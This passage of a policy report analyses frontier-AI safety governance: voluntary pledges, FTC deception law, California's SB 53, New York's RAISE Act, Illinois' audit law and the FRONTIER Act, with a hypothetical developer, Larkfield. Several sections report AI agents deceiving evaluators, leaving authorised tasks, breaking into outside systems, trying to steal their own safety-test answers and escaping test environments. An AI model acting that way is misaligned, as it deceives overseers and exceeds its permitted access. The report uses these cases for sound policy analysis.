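The chemical association later made outside certification a condition of membership. The Joint Commitment improves on early Responsible Care by having an outside auditor from the start, but it too has no penalties.

### Models that companies held back

Companies sometimes restrain themselves when no law requires it. On September 28, 2026, the day before the White House meeting, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Journal reported that the model showed more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

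This is good evidence that OpenAI's tests can stop a release. Shelving a flagship model is expensive, and if the company tested only for show, it would presumably have released the model on time. Anthropic's decision in April to limit the release of Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability is similar evidence. The Future of Life Institute recounts that Anthropic also gave up a Pentagon contract rather than allow unrestricted use of its model. It adds that when an interviewer later pressed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about the model's possible role in a deadly military strike, he did not know how the military had used it but maintained that the use did not cross the company's red lines.

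OpenAI made its decision under some legal pressure, however. By late September the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal agency that polices deceptive business practices, had been investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies for weeks, according to AI Central. California law already required OpenAI to follow its published framework. OpenAI also had a commercial reason, since few businesses want to buy an agent that acts outside its task. It released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, so it went without a new flagship for only weeks. A year's delay while a rival pulled ahead would test the company's commitment much more.

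On November 24, Axios reported that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. Both companies reportedly had models that were far more powerful than their public ones and had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

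The staff doubts are compatible with the restraint, since the companies had not released the models in question. But they point to a risk that arises before release. In Seoul, the companies promised not to develop a model at all if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. If employees find a model hard to contain, that promise may already apply, and nobody outside the company can tell.

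The public also hears about only some of the decisions. Shelving a flagship model makes the news, but a generous reading of a borderline result usually does not. A few well-known cases show that a company can withhold a model, but working out how often this happens would require a record of every time a model came close to a threshold.

### Broken promises as deception

A voluntary promise can have legal consequences. The FTC Act forbids "unfair or deceptive" business practices. A statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something that matters to their choice, and the FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive. The agency has used this power for years against companies that broke their own privacy policies, even though many of them had no legal obligation to make those promises.

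The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deception. It obtains an order telling the company to stop, and can seek fines if the company violates the order. Facebook accepted such an order in 2012 after the FTC charged it with deceiving users about privacy, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had violated the order.

The same reasoning could apply to AI safety. If a company falsely tells business customers that an independent auditor has checked its safety controls, the FTC would have a fairly simple case.

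Most pledges are much less specific than that. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official of CFIUS, the US committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks, analyzes the Joint Commitment. Its signatories wrote that they "believe" each company "should" implement the four layers. The former official points out that a government lawyer would strike both words from a CFIUS agreement because nobody could ever prove them false. The Joint Commitment ends more firmly, with the statement that the companies "are committed to doing this". But the FTC would still have to show what "robust" controls are before it could show that a company lacked them.

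A company can also withdraw a promise before breaking it. The four companies that weakened their pause pledges did so by revising their frameworks, and a customer who reads the current version is not misled about what the company now promises. The FTC might object if a company quietly changed its policy while still advertising the old one. Stelling and colleagues note that outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible update from a retreat without a log of changes and the reasons for them.

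Finally, the FTC has to choose to bring the case. Private citizens cannot sue under the FTC Act, although state attorneys general can use similar state laws. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, opened the current investigation, even though he has warned that companies may be using safety as a "moat", meaning that they lobby for rules that keep competitors out. That warning might suggest little interest in enforcing safety pledges, but the law firm Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that both Ferguson and Trump have emphasised strict enforcement of existing laws.

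Incidents in which AI agents broke into other organisations' systems prompted the investigation, which covers what companies disclosed and how they contained their agents. This is closer to punishing harm after the fact than to checking whether companies kept their pledges. According to AI Central, the agency also plans to compel testimony from METR, a nonprofit that audited several of the incidents. This could reveal useful facts, but it might also make companies more careful about what they let auditors see.

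Treating broken pledges as deception works best against companies that made clear promises. The FTC can enforce a promise to have a named auditor test every model by a fixed date, but it has almost nothing to enforce if a company only promises to take safety seriously. Lawyers who understand this will advise their clients to make vague pledges.

### The case for the 2026 pledge

In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) is more favourable to the accord than most of its critics. Londono considers it in many ways a positive step and sees it as a path toward a self-regulatory standard for frontier AI, but cautions that other questions about governing frontier AI remain unanswered.

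There is a reasonable argument for starting this way. The companies know more about their models than any regulator does, and a law that prescribed particular safeguards could be out of date within a year. The National Law Review argues that a requirement to have working controls and independent tests should stay current longer. Banks and other companies have long used the same sequence of internal controls, internal checks, outside audit and board oversight. The accord says its steps might later become "laws or regulations", and a voluntary trial could help Congress write them.

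Wang and colleagues concluded from the 2023 commitments that promises should be precise, fit the particular kind of company, and be verifiable by the public. The Joint Commitment does reasonably well on fit, since it is aimed at companies that train and deploy frontier models, although Nvidia, which is better known for selling chips, signed the same text as OpenAI. It does badly on precision, and worst on verification because the auditors' reports can stay private. If nothing changes, Congress might in two years have little to go on except six companies' assurances that the system works.

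Companies could easily fix this without a law by publishing their auditors' names, what the auditors were allowed to see, and a summary of the findings. Anthropic already has a web page listing its commitments and what it has done about each. Wang and colleagues present the page as a model for other companies, though it is still Anthropic's own account.

### Larkfield gives its word

This time Larkfield has signed the Joint Commitment and hired an auditor. It has also promised in its public framework to add stronger safeguards before release if a model crosses the hacking threshold. Its new model has a borderline result, and the launch is three weeks away.

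The four layers all work. Larkfield's monitoring picked up the result, the internal team confirms that the staff ran the test properly, and the auditor finds that the controls are operating as intended. The board committee receives all three reports, but none has to include a finding on whether the model crossed the threshold. The accord does not require an answer before launch, though a determined director could insist on one.

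Under the pledge, Larkfield could delay the launch and add the safeguards, as a cautious company would. It could also decide that the favourable reading is right and release on time, or revise the framework so that a borderline result clearly counts as a pass.

If Larkfield reads the data favourably and announces that the model "stayed below our threshold", the FTC would struggle to call that deceptive, because the data can support it. If Larkfield's sales team tells hospitals that independent auditors found the model safe, that is false, because the auditor only checked that the controls worked. The FTC could act on that claim, but only if someone shows it what the auditor's report says.

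## Laws that make companies publish their own evaluations

California's SB 53 turned some of the companies' pledges into law. Since January 1, 2026, the biggest developers have had to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report on each new frontier model by the day they release it. The company still chooses the tests, sets the thresholds and decides whether to release. New York and Illinois have since copied most of the law. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine considers the three laws a de facto national standard, because developers will operate in those states as well as everywhere else.

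### Who has to do what under SB 53

The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or started training, a frontier model. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

Every frontier developer must publish a basic report with each new model, tell the state about serious incidents, and avoid false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Only large developers need a safety framework, and only they face the law's fines. A well-funded start-up with a powerful model and few customers could therefore break the law by lying about its model without owing a fine under it.

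The framework must describe how the company "approaches" ten topics. The most important are the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities, the safeguards it applies when a model crosses one, and how it reviews both before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house. Others include protecting model weights from theft, responding to incidents, and managing the risk that a model used inside the company circumvents oversight. The law does not set a minimum for any of them. For example, one topic is the use of third parties to assess risks and safeguards, and a company that wrote "we use none" would probably comply.

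A large developer must comply with the framework it publishes, and METR's guide to these laws describes the commitments in it as legally binding. The company can change them, but it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change. This gives outsiders much of the information they lacked under the voluntary pledges, when it was hard to tell whether a company had sensibly updated its commitments or retreated from them.

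### What the company publishes with a new model

The basic report gives the model's release date, supported languages, intended uses and similar facts, but little about safety. A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the extent to which third-party evaluators took part, and other steps it took under its framework. It can put all this in a system card, the document of test results that leading companies already tended to publish with a new model.

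The company can publish its report when it releases the model, so no outsider needs to have read the report beforehand. The law also doesn't require the company to pass any test. A developer could lawfully release a model while reporting that the model had crossed a threshold, that the developer had applied the safeguard its framework calls for, and that no outsider had checked either claim.

Companies may redact trade secrets and anything whose publication would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the full version for five years. These terms are fairly strict on paper, but the law does not require anyone to check whether a redaction was necessary.

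### What the state learns about internal models

Under the law, a company "deploys" a model when it makes the model available to a third party, so it doesn't have to publish a report on a model that only its own staff use. This is a large exception because, as Axios reported in November, OpenAI and Anthropic have internal models far more powerful than the ones they sell.

A large developer must send the California Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it sets and tells the office about. The summaries are confidential and exempt from public records requests. The state may therefore learn about models that employees find hard to contain, but what it learns depends on what the company chose to assess.

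### Which incidents count

A frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The deadlines matter less than the definition, which has four parts:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to model weights without permission, and this results in death or injury
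- a catastrophic risk comes about and does harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is a good test of this list. In a letter to OpenAI, state attorneys general, including Iowa's, describe an intrusion lasting several days in which OpenAI's agent tried to steal the answers to its own safety evaluation (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). Unless the intrusion injured somebody or did more than $1 billion of damage, only the part about deception could apply. OpenAI's lawyers could argue that the agent deceived Hugging Face rather than OpenAI, or that stealing an answer key does not raise the risk of a catastrophe. They might lose, but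 it is odd that the list leaves room for these arguments in such an alarming case.

OpenAI disclosed the breach publicly anyway. Within a few weeks, Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute also announced serious failures to contain agents, according to LawAI (2026), a legal research institute. If companies become less forthcoming, California's definition would let many such episodes go unreported.

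### How New York differs

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amended version on March 27, 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The amendment brought it close to California's law, and the two now share the definitions of frontier model, large developer, catastrophic risk and critical safety incident, as well as the ten topics of the framework. The table lists the main differences, based on the California text and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

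| Point | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Framework | Describes how the company "approaches" each topic | Describes "in detail" how the company "handles" each topic |
| Deadline for ordinary incidents | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the company determines, or has good reason to believe, that one has occurred |
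| Summaries on internal use | Every three months, or on a reasonable schedule the company sets | Every three months, or on a reasonable schedule the state agrees to |
| Registration | None | A statement of ownership and contacts, which the company renews at least every two years, plus a share of the regulator's costs |
| New reporting duties | Need a new law | A new office in the Department of Financial Services can consider adding them by regulation |
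| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Whistleblowers | Protects staff who work on serious safety risks | No provisions |

A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current registration statement, which covers its owners, addresses and contact people. This resembles licensing, but the act gives the office no safety grounds for rejecting a statement. A company that fails to file owes $1,000 a day, a small amount compared with what some of these companies earn.

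The most important difference is probably that New York's office can make regulations. If the first reports contain too little information, the office can ask for more without going back to the legislature, while California would have to pass another bill.

The act was stricter before it was amended. MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, reports that the earlier version would have barred developers from releasing a model they had judged to pose an unreasonable risk of at least 100 serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Fines could have reached $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Developers would still have assessed the risk themselves, but a developer that had recorded an unreasonable risk could not lawfully have released the model.

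### "Trust but verify"

After Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's stricter bill in 2024, he asked a group of academics how the state should regulate frontier models instead. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Chayes, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2025), recommended an approach called "trust but verify", which SB 53 draws on.

In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, published the fullest account of the reasoning behind these laws, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026). The paper argues that because AI changes so fast, a government that acts early may lock in rules that do not work, while one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. Companies have much of the technical expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own safety practices and requires them to disclose the evidence behind those practices. Public bodies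 check the claims, and legislators use what they learn to write better rules later.

Bailey (2026) defends the three state laws on similar grounds in *Regulating the Frontier*, a report for the American Enterprise Institute, a centre-right think tank. Bailey calls mandated transparency the right starting point and credits it with holding developers to their safety commitments.

The events of 2026 give this argument some support. Singer and colleagues point out that since SB 53 passed, once hypothetical risks have been documented, with models finding unknown software flaws and getting into outside databases. A detailed list of tests written into law in September 2025 would probably have missed some of the risks that mattered most by the following summer. A framework that the company must keep up to date can at least change with the technology.

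SB 53 is weak on verification. It gives the state reports from companies and lets the Attorney General sue, but it does not give any agency the right to test a model. An earlier draft included provisions on third-party assessment, but the final law does not. A California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysis called the bill a "very light-touch approach". Chayes and colleagues had warned that transparency alone is insufficient, citing tobacco companies that distorted public understanding despite the available evidence. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) quotes that warning to criticize the law their work inspired. The group, which campaigns for stronger AI rules, is right that the law relies much more on trusting companies than on verifying what they report.

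Singer and colleagues accept that more should follow SB 53. They want California to strengthen the people and institutions that evaluate models, ensure the government gets enough information on serious incidents, and prepare for recursive self-improvement, in which AI takes over the work of building better AI. They also list choices the state still has to make, such as how detailed a framework must be and how to sort incident reports by urgency. These gaps are large, and verification depends mostly on closing the first, the capacity to evaluate models.

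Scott Singer, the lead writer of this paper, was also a lead writer of the 2025 report, which Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar helped to lead. Cuéllar now works at Anthropic, and another contributor has moved to the Office of Emergency Services. The contributors know the law better than almost anyone, but they are partly assessing their own design.

The theory also depends on reports that people can compare, like the emissions reports that chemical factories had to file. The preamble to SB 53 calls for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting", but the law itself lets each company choose its own tests and thresholds and summarise the results as it likes. If one company reports that its model "did not meet our high threshold" and another that its model "showed moderate uplift", a legislator learns little about which model is more dangerous.

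### The first year in practice

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, thought it was too soon to judge the law when it was a month old, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). The first public accusation of a breach came the same week.

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, with a safety report. The company's Preparedness Framework requires special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, compared the report with the framework. Fortune (2026) reported that the model had triggered the "high" threshold and that the group found no sign that OpenAI had put those safeguards in place before release.

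OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework. It said the extra safeguards are necessary only when a model poses a high cybersecurity risk and can also work autonomously over long periods. But the company conceded that the wording was "ambiguous", and it had used the new model's safety report to clarify what it meant.

Disclosure partly worked as it should here. A small group with no access to OpenAI's systems found a possible violation by comparing two public documents, and OpenAI had to explain itself. But the dispute then became about what OpenAI had meant by its own sentence, which it clarified when it released the model in question. SB 53 excuses a misleading statement if it was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances. It has no such exception for failing to follow a framework, so a court would have to decide what the ambiguous sentence required.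 Companies now have a reason to remove such ambiguities, most easily by promising less.

Companies can also choose which promises to put in the binding document. Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for the California law in December 2025 and kept its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. A company that does this can argue that the law doesn't bind it to its more ambitious promises, but the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk still covers what it tells the public about them.

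In August 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation argued that when the three leading developers retreated from their own safety commitments, no outside standard prevented it. SB 53 makes such a retreat easier to see but still allows it.

Outside evaluation has stayed optional. In September, Anthropic chose not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to the UK AI Security Institute for testing before release. Mondaq's *AI Regulation Under Pressure* describes this as a first for a major model. SB 53 requires Anthropic to report the extent to which third parties took part in its assessments, but doesn't require the company to include the institute.

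Nobody outside the state government can yet say how many incidents companies have reported under the law, or whether they reported the ones that mattered. In 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will publish its first summary of incidents, and the Attorney General will publish a first summary of whistleblower reports. Neither summary will name companies, and the individual reports will stay exempt from public records requests.

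Some of the most visible official action against OpenAI in 2026 has relied on other laws. Florida sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, under the state's consumer protection act and common law, according to the Florida Attorney General's complaint. The FTC's investigation also rests on general consumer law. Officials may have relied on these laws because they cover any deceptive claim or harmful practice, while SB 53 covers only a short list of catastrophes.

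### Companies grading their own homework

CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* quotes Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who told reporters in September, "We cannot expect industry to simply grade its own homework." The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* makes the same complaint about all three state laws and compares independent verification to a crash test. The developer has billions of dollars at stake in the launch, and it also writes the test, decides how hard to push the model, and picks the score that counts as dangerous.

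Defenders of SB 53 can reply that it is now illegal for a large developer to lie about its evaluation results. The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, or about whether the developer follows its framework, with a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. That is a small sum for such companies, but a state lawsuit would also expose internal documents and frighten customers.

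SB 53's ban on false statements works only if someone discovers them, and employees are best placed to do so. The law protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a serious danger or a violation to the authorities. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, objects that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. This matters less for catching false statements, because they violate SB 53 and California's general whistleblower law already protects any employee who reports a violation of state law. The narrow definition mostly hurts employees outside the safety teams who see something dangerous that breaks no rule.

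Laws that make companies publish their own evaluations can't easily deal with a weak test that is honestly reported. Suppose a developer wants to know whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon. It asks the model 50 textbook questions but never checks whether the model can guide a beginner through the laboratory work, which is the harder and more relevant question. The model scores below the company's threshold. The company publishes the score, notes that no outsiders took part, and releases the model. It has told the truth and followed its framework, so it has almost certainly complied with the law.

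The Attorney General would have a better case if the company also claimed that the model "gives no meaningful help to weapon makers". Fifty textbook questions cannot support that claim, so it might be misleading. The company would answer that it spoke in good faith, and a court would then have to decide whether the test could reasonably lead to that conclusion. A judge can therefore consider the quality of a test, but only if the company overstates what the test showed, so a careful lawyer will tell the company to publish the score without the conclusion.

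Publication still helps, because an independent scientist who reads about the 50 questions can point out what is missing, and a company that expects this may design a better test. But the law requires only summaries, so a company might write "we evaluated the model's biological knowledge" without explaining how. Americans for Responsible Innovation predicted in 2025 that without outside verification the state would enforce SB 53 only in fairly egregious cases. I expect even less enforcement against weak tests, since a weak test that the company describes accurately isn't a violation.

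California's government has moved toward the critics' view. In September 2026 Newsom signed two bills that set standards for independent AI auditors and verifiers. On November 18 he published recommendations that the state, rather than the companies, should set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout a model's development and use (Random Length News, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, 2026). The legislature has not yet acted on these recommendations.

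Stronger rules are following within about a year of the first ones, which supporters of "trust but verify" could see as the plan working. But it is hard to say how much the reports that SB 53 requires contributed to this. The announcement came after dozens of incidents in which models escaped their testing environments, and the public learned of the best-known ones from the companies' own announcements.

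### Larkfield files its report

As a large developer, Larkfield must publish a transparency report by launch day, and it has to decide what to write about the borderline hacking result.

Larkfield's lawyers might first argue that the company can leave the result out. The law requires results only for assessments of catastrophic risk, and helping a human hacker probably falls outside California's definition. Larkfield would also have to summarise the other steps it took under its framework. On a narrow reading of that requirement, it could mention that it had run a hacking test and omit the score.

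Suppose the company openly reports that the result was borderline, that it read the data as falling below its threshold, and that no outside evaluator took part. It still launches on schedule without the stronger safeguards. The public is better off than under the Joint Commitment, because rival researchers and hospital security teams can read about the doubt and take precautions, but they can do so only from the day the model goes on sale.

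If the Attorney General believes that the model crossed the threshold, the state can sue Larkfield for not following its own framework. The state would have to prove that its reading of an ambiguous result is correct, on a test that Larkfield designed. Larkfield could also rewrite the threshold before launch so that the result clearly passes, and would then have 30 days to publish the change and a justification.

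The case would be different if one of Larkfield's evaluators had written in an email that the model was over the threshold and a manager had told her to call it borderline. SB 53 protects employees like her. If she took the email to the Attorney General, it would be evidence that Larkfield's report, which looked honest, was misleading.

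## Yearly audits of whether a company follows its own rules

Illinois took most of its frontier AI law from California and added a yearly audit, in which each large developer will have to let an outside auditor check whether it follows its own safety framework. In California, outsiders who suspect a violation have to rely on what the company publishes. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audit requirement as a move from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its processes work as intended.

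### One audit cycle under SB 315

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. Section 10(d) of the text published by the Illinois General Assembly requires the same large developers that California's law covers to hire an auditor every year. The requirement starts on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later.

Illinois law's requirement to have a framework takes effect on the same January day, so an auditor who arrived that week would have little to examine. The act sets no deadline for finishing the audit, and the first reports may not appear until late 2028 or even 2029. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, suggest that developers run a trial audit before then.

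The company chooses and pays the auditor, and no public body has to approve the choice. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting people who understand frontier model safety. An accounting firm that brings in a few specialists could therefore qualify. Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the results.

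These bans rule out the most blatant deals, but an auditor that wants next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient. A field experiment in India found that pollution auditors reported more truthfully under a scheme in which factories neither picked nor paid them. The act also doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a firm may audit a company it advises on other matters.

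The auditor gets all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of everything the company publishes under the act. To protect trade secrets or security, the company may make the auditor read documents on its premises, restrict note-taking and copying, and require confidentiality. These restrictions are sensible for a document describing how the company guards its model weights. They could also weaken the audit, because an auditor who can't take notes on a long technical report will struggle to defend a critical finding if the company disputes it.

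The audit covers compliance with all of section 10, which is broader than the framework. The auditor checks whether the framework addresses the ten topics the law lists and whether the company followed the framework. It also checks whether the company published its reports on new models, sent the state its summaries on internal use, and avoided misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Section 10 also contains the redaction rules, and because the auditor sees the full documents, it can judge whether a redaction was necessary. Nobody has that job in California. The deadlines for reporting incidents are in a different section, so the audit does not cover them.

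The auditor's report must include:

- whether the company "substantially complied"
- any material deviations, the reasons for them, and recommendations for improving compliance
- a detailed assessment of the company's internal controls, including whether it has given senior staff the power to carry them out
- the names of the people who worked on the audit, any conflicts of interest they have, and how the firm manages them
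- the methods used and the kind of information reviewed

The lead auditor must sign the audit report. Its assessment of internal controls may be the most useful part, because a worrying test result changes little if the person who receives it has no power to delay a launch.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It sends the same redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. Either can request access to the report, but the company may redact what it provides, so the state normally sees no more than the public does. The company must keep the full version while a frontier model is deployed and for five years afterward. The act exempts unredacted copies held by the state from public records requests, so legislators apparently expected the state to obtain one occasionally, perhaps through a lawsuit.

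A company that skips the audit or breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Only the Attorney General can sue. A critical report carries no penalty by itself, and the company doesn't have to follow its recommendations. But a signed finding that a company broke its framework would give the Attorney General strong initial evidence for a lawsuit.

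### How a weak framework passes

Suppose two developers, Alder and Birch, each test whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon. In its framework, Alder promises four weeks of testing by outside biologists before every release, while Birch writes that it "may consider outside testing where appropriate". Under pressure to launch, Alder stops after two weeks, and Birch has two of its own engineers test the model for an afternoon.

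Alder's auditor reports a material deviation and Birch's reports none, even though Alder knows far more about its model than Birch does and Alder's release is probably safer.

Scott Wisor is policy director of Secure AI, a nonprofit that helped shape the Illinois bill. He made a similar point when Pritzker signed it, saying that a developer could do everything in its framework and still release something risky (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). Wisor called the law a huge step forward, and next he wants outside evaluators to judge whether models are ready for release. Section 10(d) does not require that kind of adequacy assessment.

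The audit could even weaken frameworks, because a company that expects an auditor has a reason to write a vague sentence like Birch's instead of one like Alder's. Many companies' frameworks are already vague about the biggest decisions. But a company must publish and justify any material change, as in California, which gives it some reason not to weaken its framework.

An adherence audit can still catch a company that skips a promised step without disclosing it. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, an auditor could have checked whether OpenAI's extra safeguards were in place, which the Midas Project could not do. The auditor would still have had to decide what OpenAI's ambiguous sentence required, and the Illinois act doesn't specify whose interpretation prevails.

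### The same clause in the FRONTIER Act

Section 4(c) of the FRONTIER Act, in the July text from the U.S. House of Representatives, repeats much of the Illinois clause word for word. The rules on pay, financial interests, security limits and the contents of the report are nearly identical. The two differ mainly in the provisions around these rules.

| Point | Illinois SB 315 | FRONTIER Act, July text |
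|---|---|---|
| Who needs an audit | Developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year | Developers with revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over 36 months |
| Earliest start | January 1, 2028 | One year after enactment |
| What the auditor checks | Everything in section 10, including public reports and statements | Whether the company follows its framework |
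| Who decides what the framework must contain | The law lists ten topics and the company decides the rest | The Commerce Department sets minimum requirements |
| Access | Materials | Materials, records, staff and systems |
| What the government receives | A redacted report | A redacted report, plus an unredacted copy for the Commerce Department |
| Highest fine | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | $1 million per violation, with each day counting separately |

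The minimum requirements matter most, because an audit of whether a company keeps its promises is worth more when someone else has set a minimum for those promises. Commerce could, for example, require outside testing for biological risks, which would make the sentence in Birch's framework unlawful. The auditor would still check only whether Birch followed its framework, so the government would have to notice that the framework itself fell short.

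Access to staff also helps auditors, because an engineer they interview may mention problems that documents prepared for the audit usually omit.

The government gets the unredacted copy under a separate section on redactions. Section 4(c) itself gives it only a redacted report, and Congress should make the two sections agree.

Illinois lets a company meet some of its duties by complying with a federal law instead, but only if the federal law requires audits that are at least as strict as Illinois's and cover both risk assessments and incident reporting. The FRONTIER Act's audit covers a company's framework but does not clearly cover its incident reports, so Illinois might not accept the Act as a substitute.

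### Audit clauses that did not survive

Before Illinois, California's legislature passed a similar requirement in SB 1047, which would have made developers of the largest models hire an independent auditor every year from January 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected mainly to its general design, arguing that it singled out models for their size and cost, whether or not people used them in risky settings.

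In July 2025 an Assembly committee added mandatory third-party audits to the successor bill, SB 53, and approved the bill 9–0 despite renewed objections from technology companies, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025). Developers would have had until 2030 to comply. A California Legislature analysis shows that later amendments removed the audits and raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million.

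New York got further when Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act, which included a yearly audit, in December 2025. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) explains that developers would have had to publish a redacted report and submit it to the state's homeland security division.

But Hochul had signed the act on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. Kilpatrick's *From Transparency to Oversight* noted that neither the governor's office nor the sponsors had made clear whether the audit requirement would stay. The amendments of March 2026 removed it, so it was in the statute for about three months and never applied to anyone.

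Both states dropped the clause late, in amendments that also eased other duties on developers. That looks more like bargaining than a considered judgement that audits don't work, since no state had tried them on a frontier developer.

### How Illinois kept its clause

SB 315 passed more easily, by 52 votes to 5 in the Illinois Senate and 110 to 0 in the House, according to Capitol News Illinois' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies that would have to pay for audits, supported the bill throughout. OpenAI would have preferred a federal law, but its representative told a Senate committee in April that Illinois, California and New York could lead by aligning their rules, Dougherty reports.

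TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected to the audit clause, saying Illinois would make private firms reach "highly subjective determinations" about safety compliance without national standards or certifications.

Representative Daniel Didech, the House sponsor, replied that lawmakers had looked into whether anyone could do the audits. They found a growing number of small specialist firms as well as large international accounting firms, and were "comfortable keeping it in the bill".

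Legislators amended the bill in response to concerns from Senate Republicans, Secure AI, Anthropic and the state's emergency management agency. The amendments clarified who could be an auditor, what the report should contain and how companies could protect confidential information. Legislators also moved the start date from 2027 to 2028 and ruled out lawsuits by private citizens.

TechNet worried that auditors would have to use too much judgment, whereas Wisor wants the audits to involve more of it. The act's text is closer to Wisor's description, since auditors mostly compare a company's conduct with a document. But TechNet's worry is reasonable for the rest of their work, because the act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards" without naming any for frontier AI, and two honest auditors could disagree about whether a company had "substantially" complied.

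Nobody will know how Illinois' audits work in practice until 2028 at the earliest, but two other audit mandates have run long enough to show where such schemes go wrong.

### New York City's audits of hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, requires a yearly independent audit of software that employers use in hiring and promotion. Employers must publish the results and tell applicants about the software.

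The audit is mostly arithmetic. The auditor works out what share of each group the software selects, then divides each share by the highest one. If the software picks 60% of men and 40% of women, the ratio for women is 0.67. According to AI Audits USA, a website about these audits, a ratio below 0.80 counts as a sign of possible discrimination. The law doesn't require an employer with a ratio below 0.80 to stop using the software.

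For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked whether 391 employers were complying and found that 18 had posted an audit report and 13 had posted a notice to applicants, under 5% in each case.

The true rate of compliance could be much higher, because the law leaves employers a lot of discretion over whether their software is covered. An outsider can't tell whether an employer with no report is breaking the law, uses no such software, or has decided that its software isn't covered.

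The city also had trouble telling whether companies were complying. The state comptroller examined the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The city's consumer protection department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 possible violations, AI Audits USA reports.

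DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the department handled complaints and how accurately it reviewed companies. A newsletter from the comptroller, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), adds that the department struggled most when employers disclosed nothing. The city has promised to improve enforcement.

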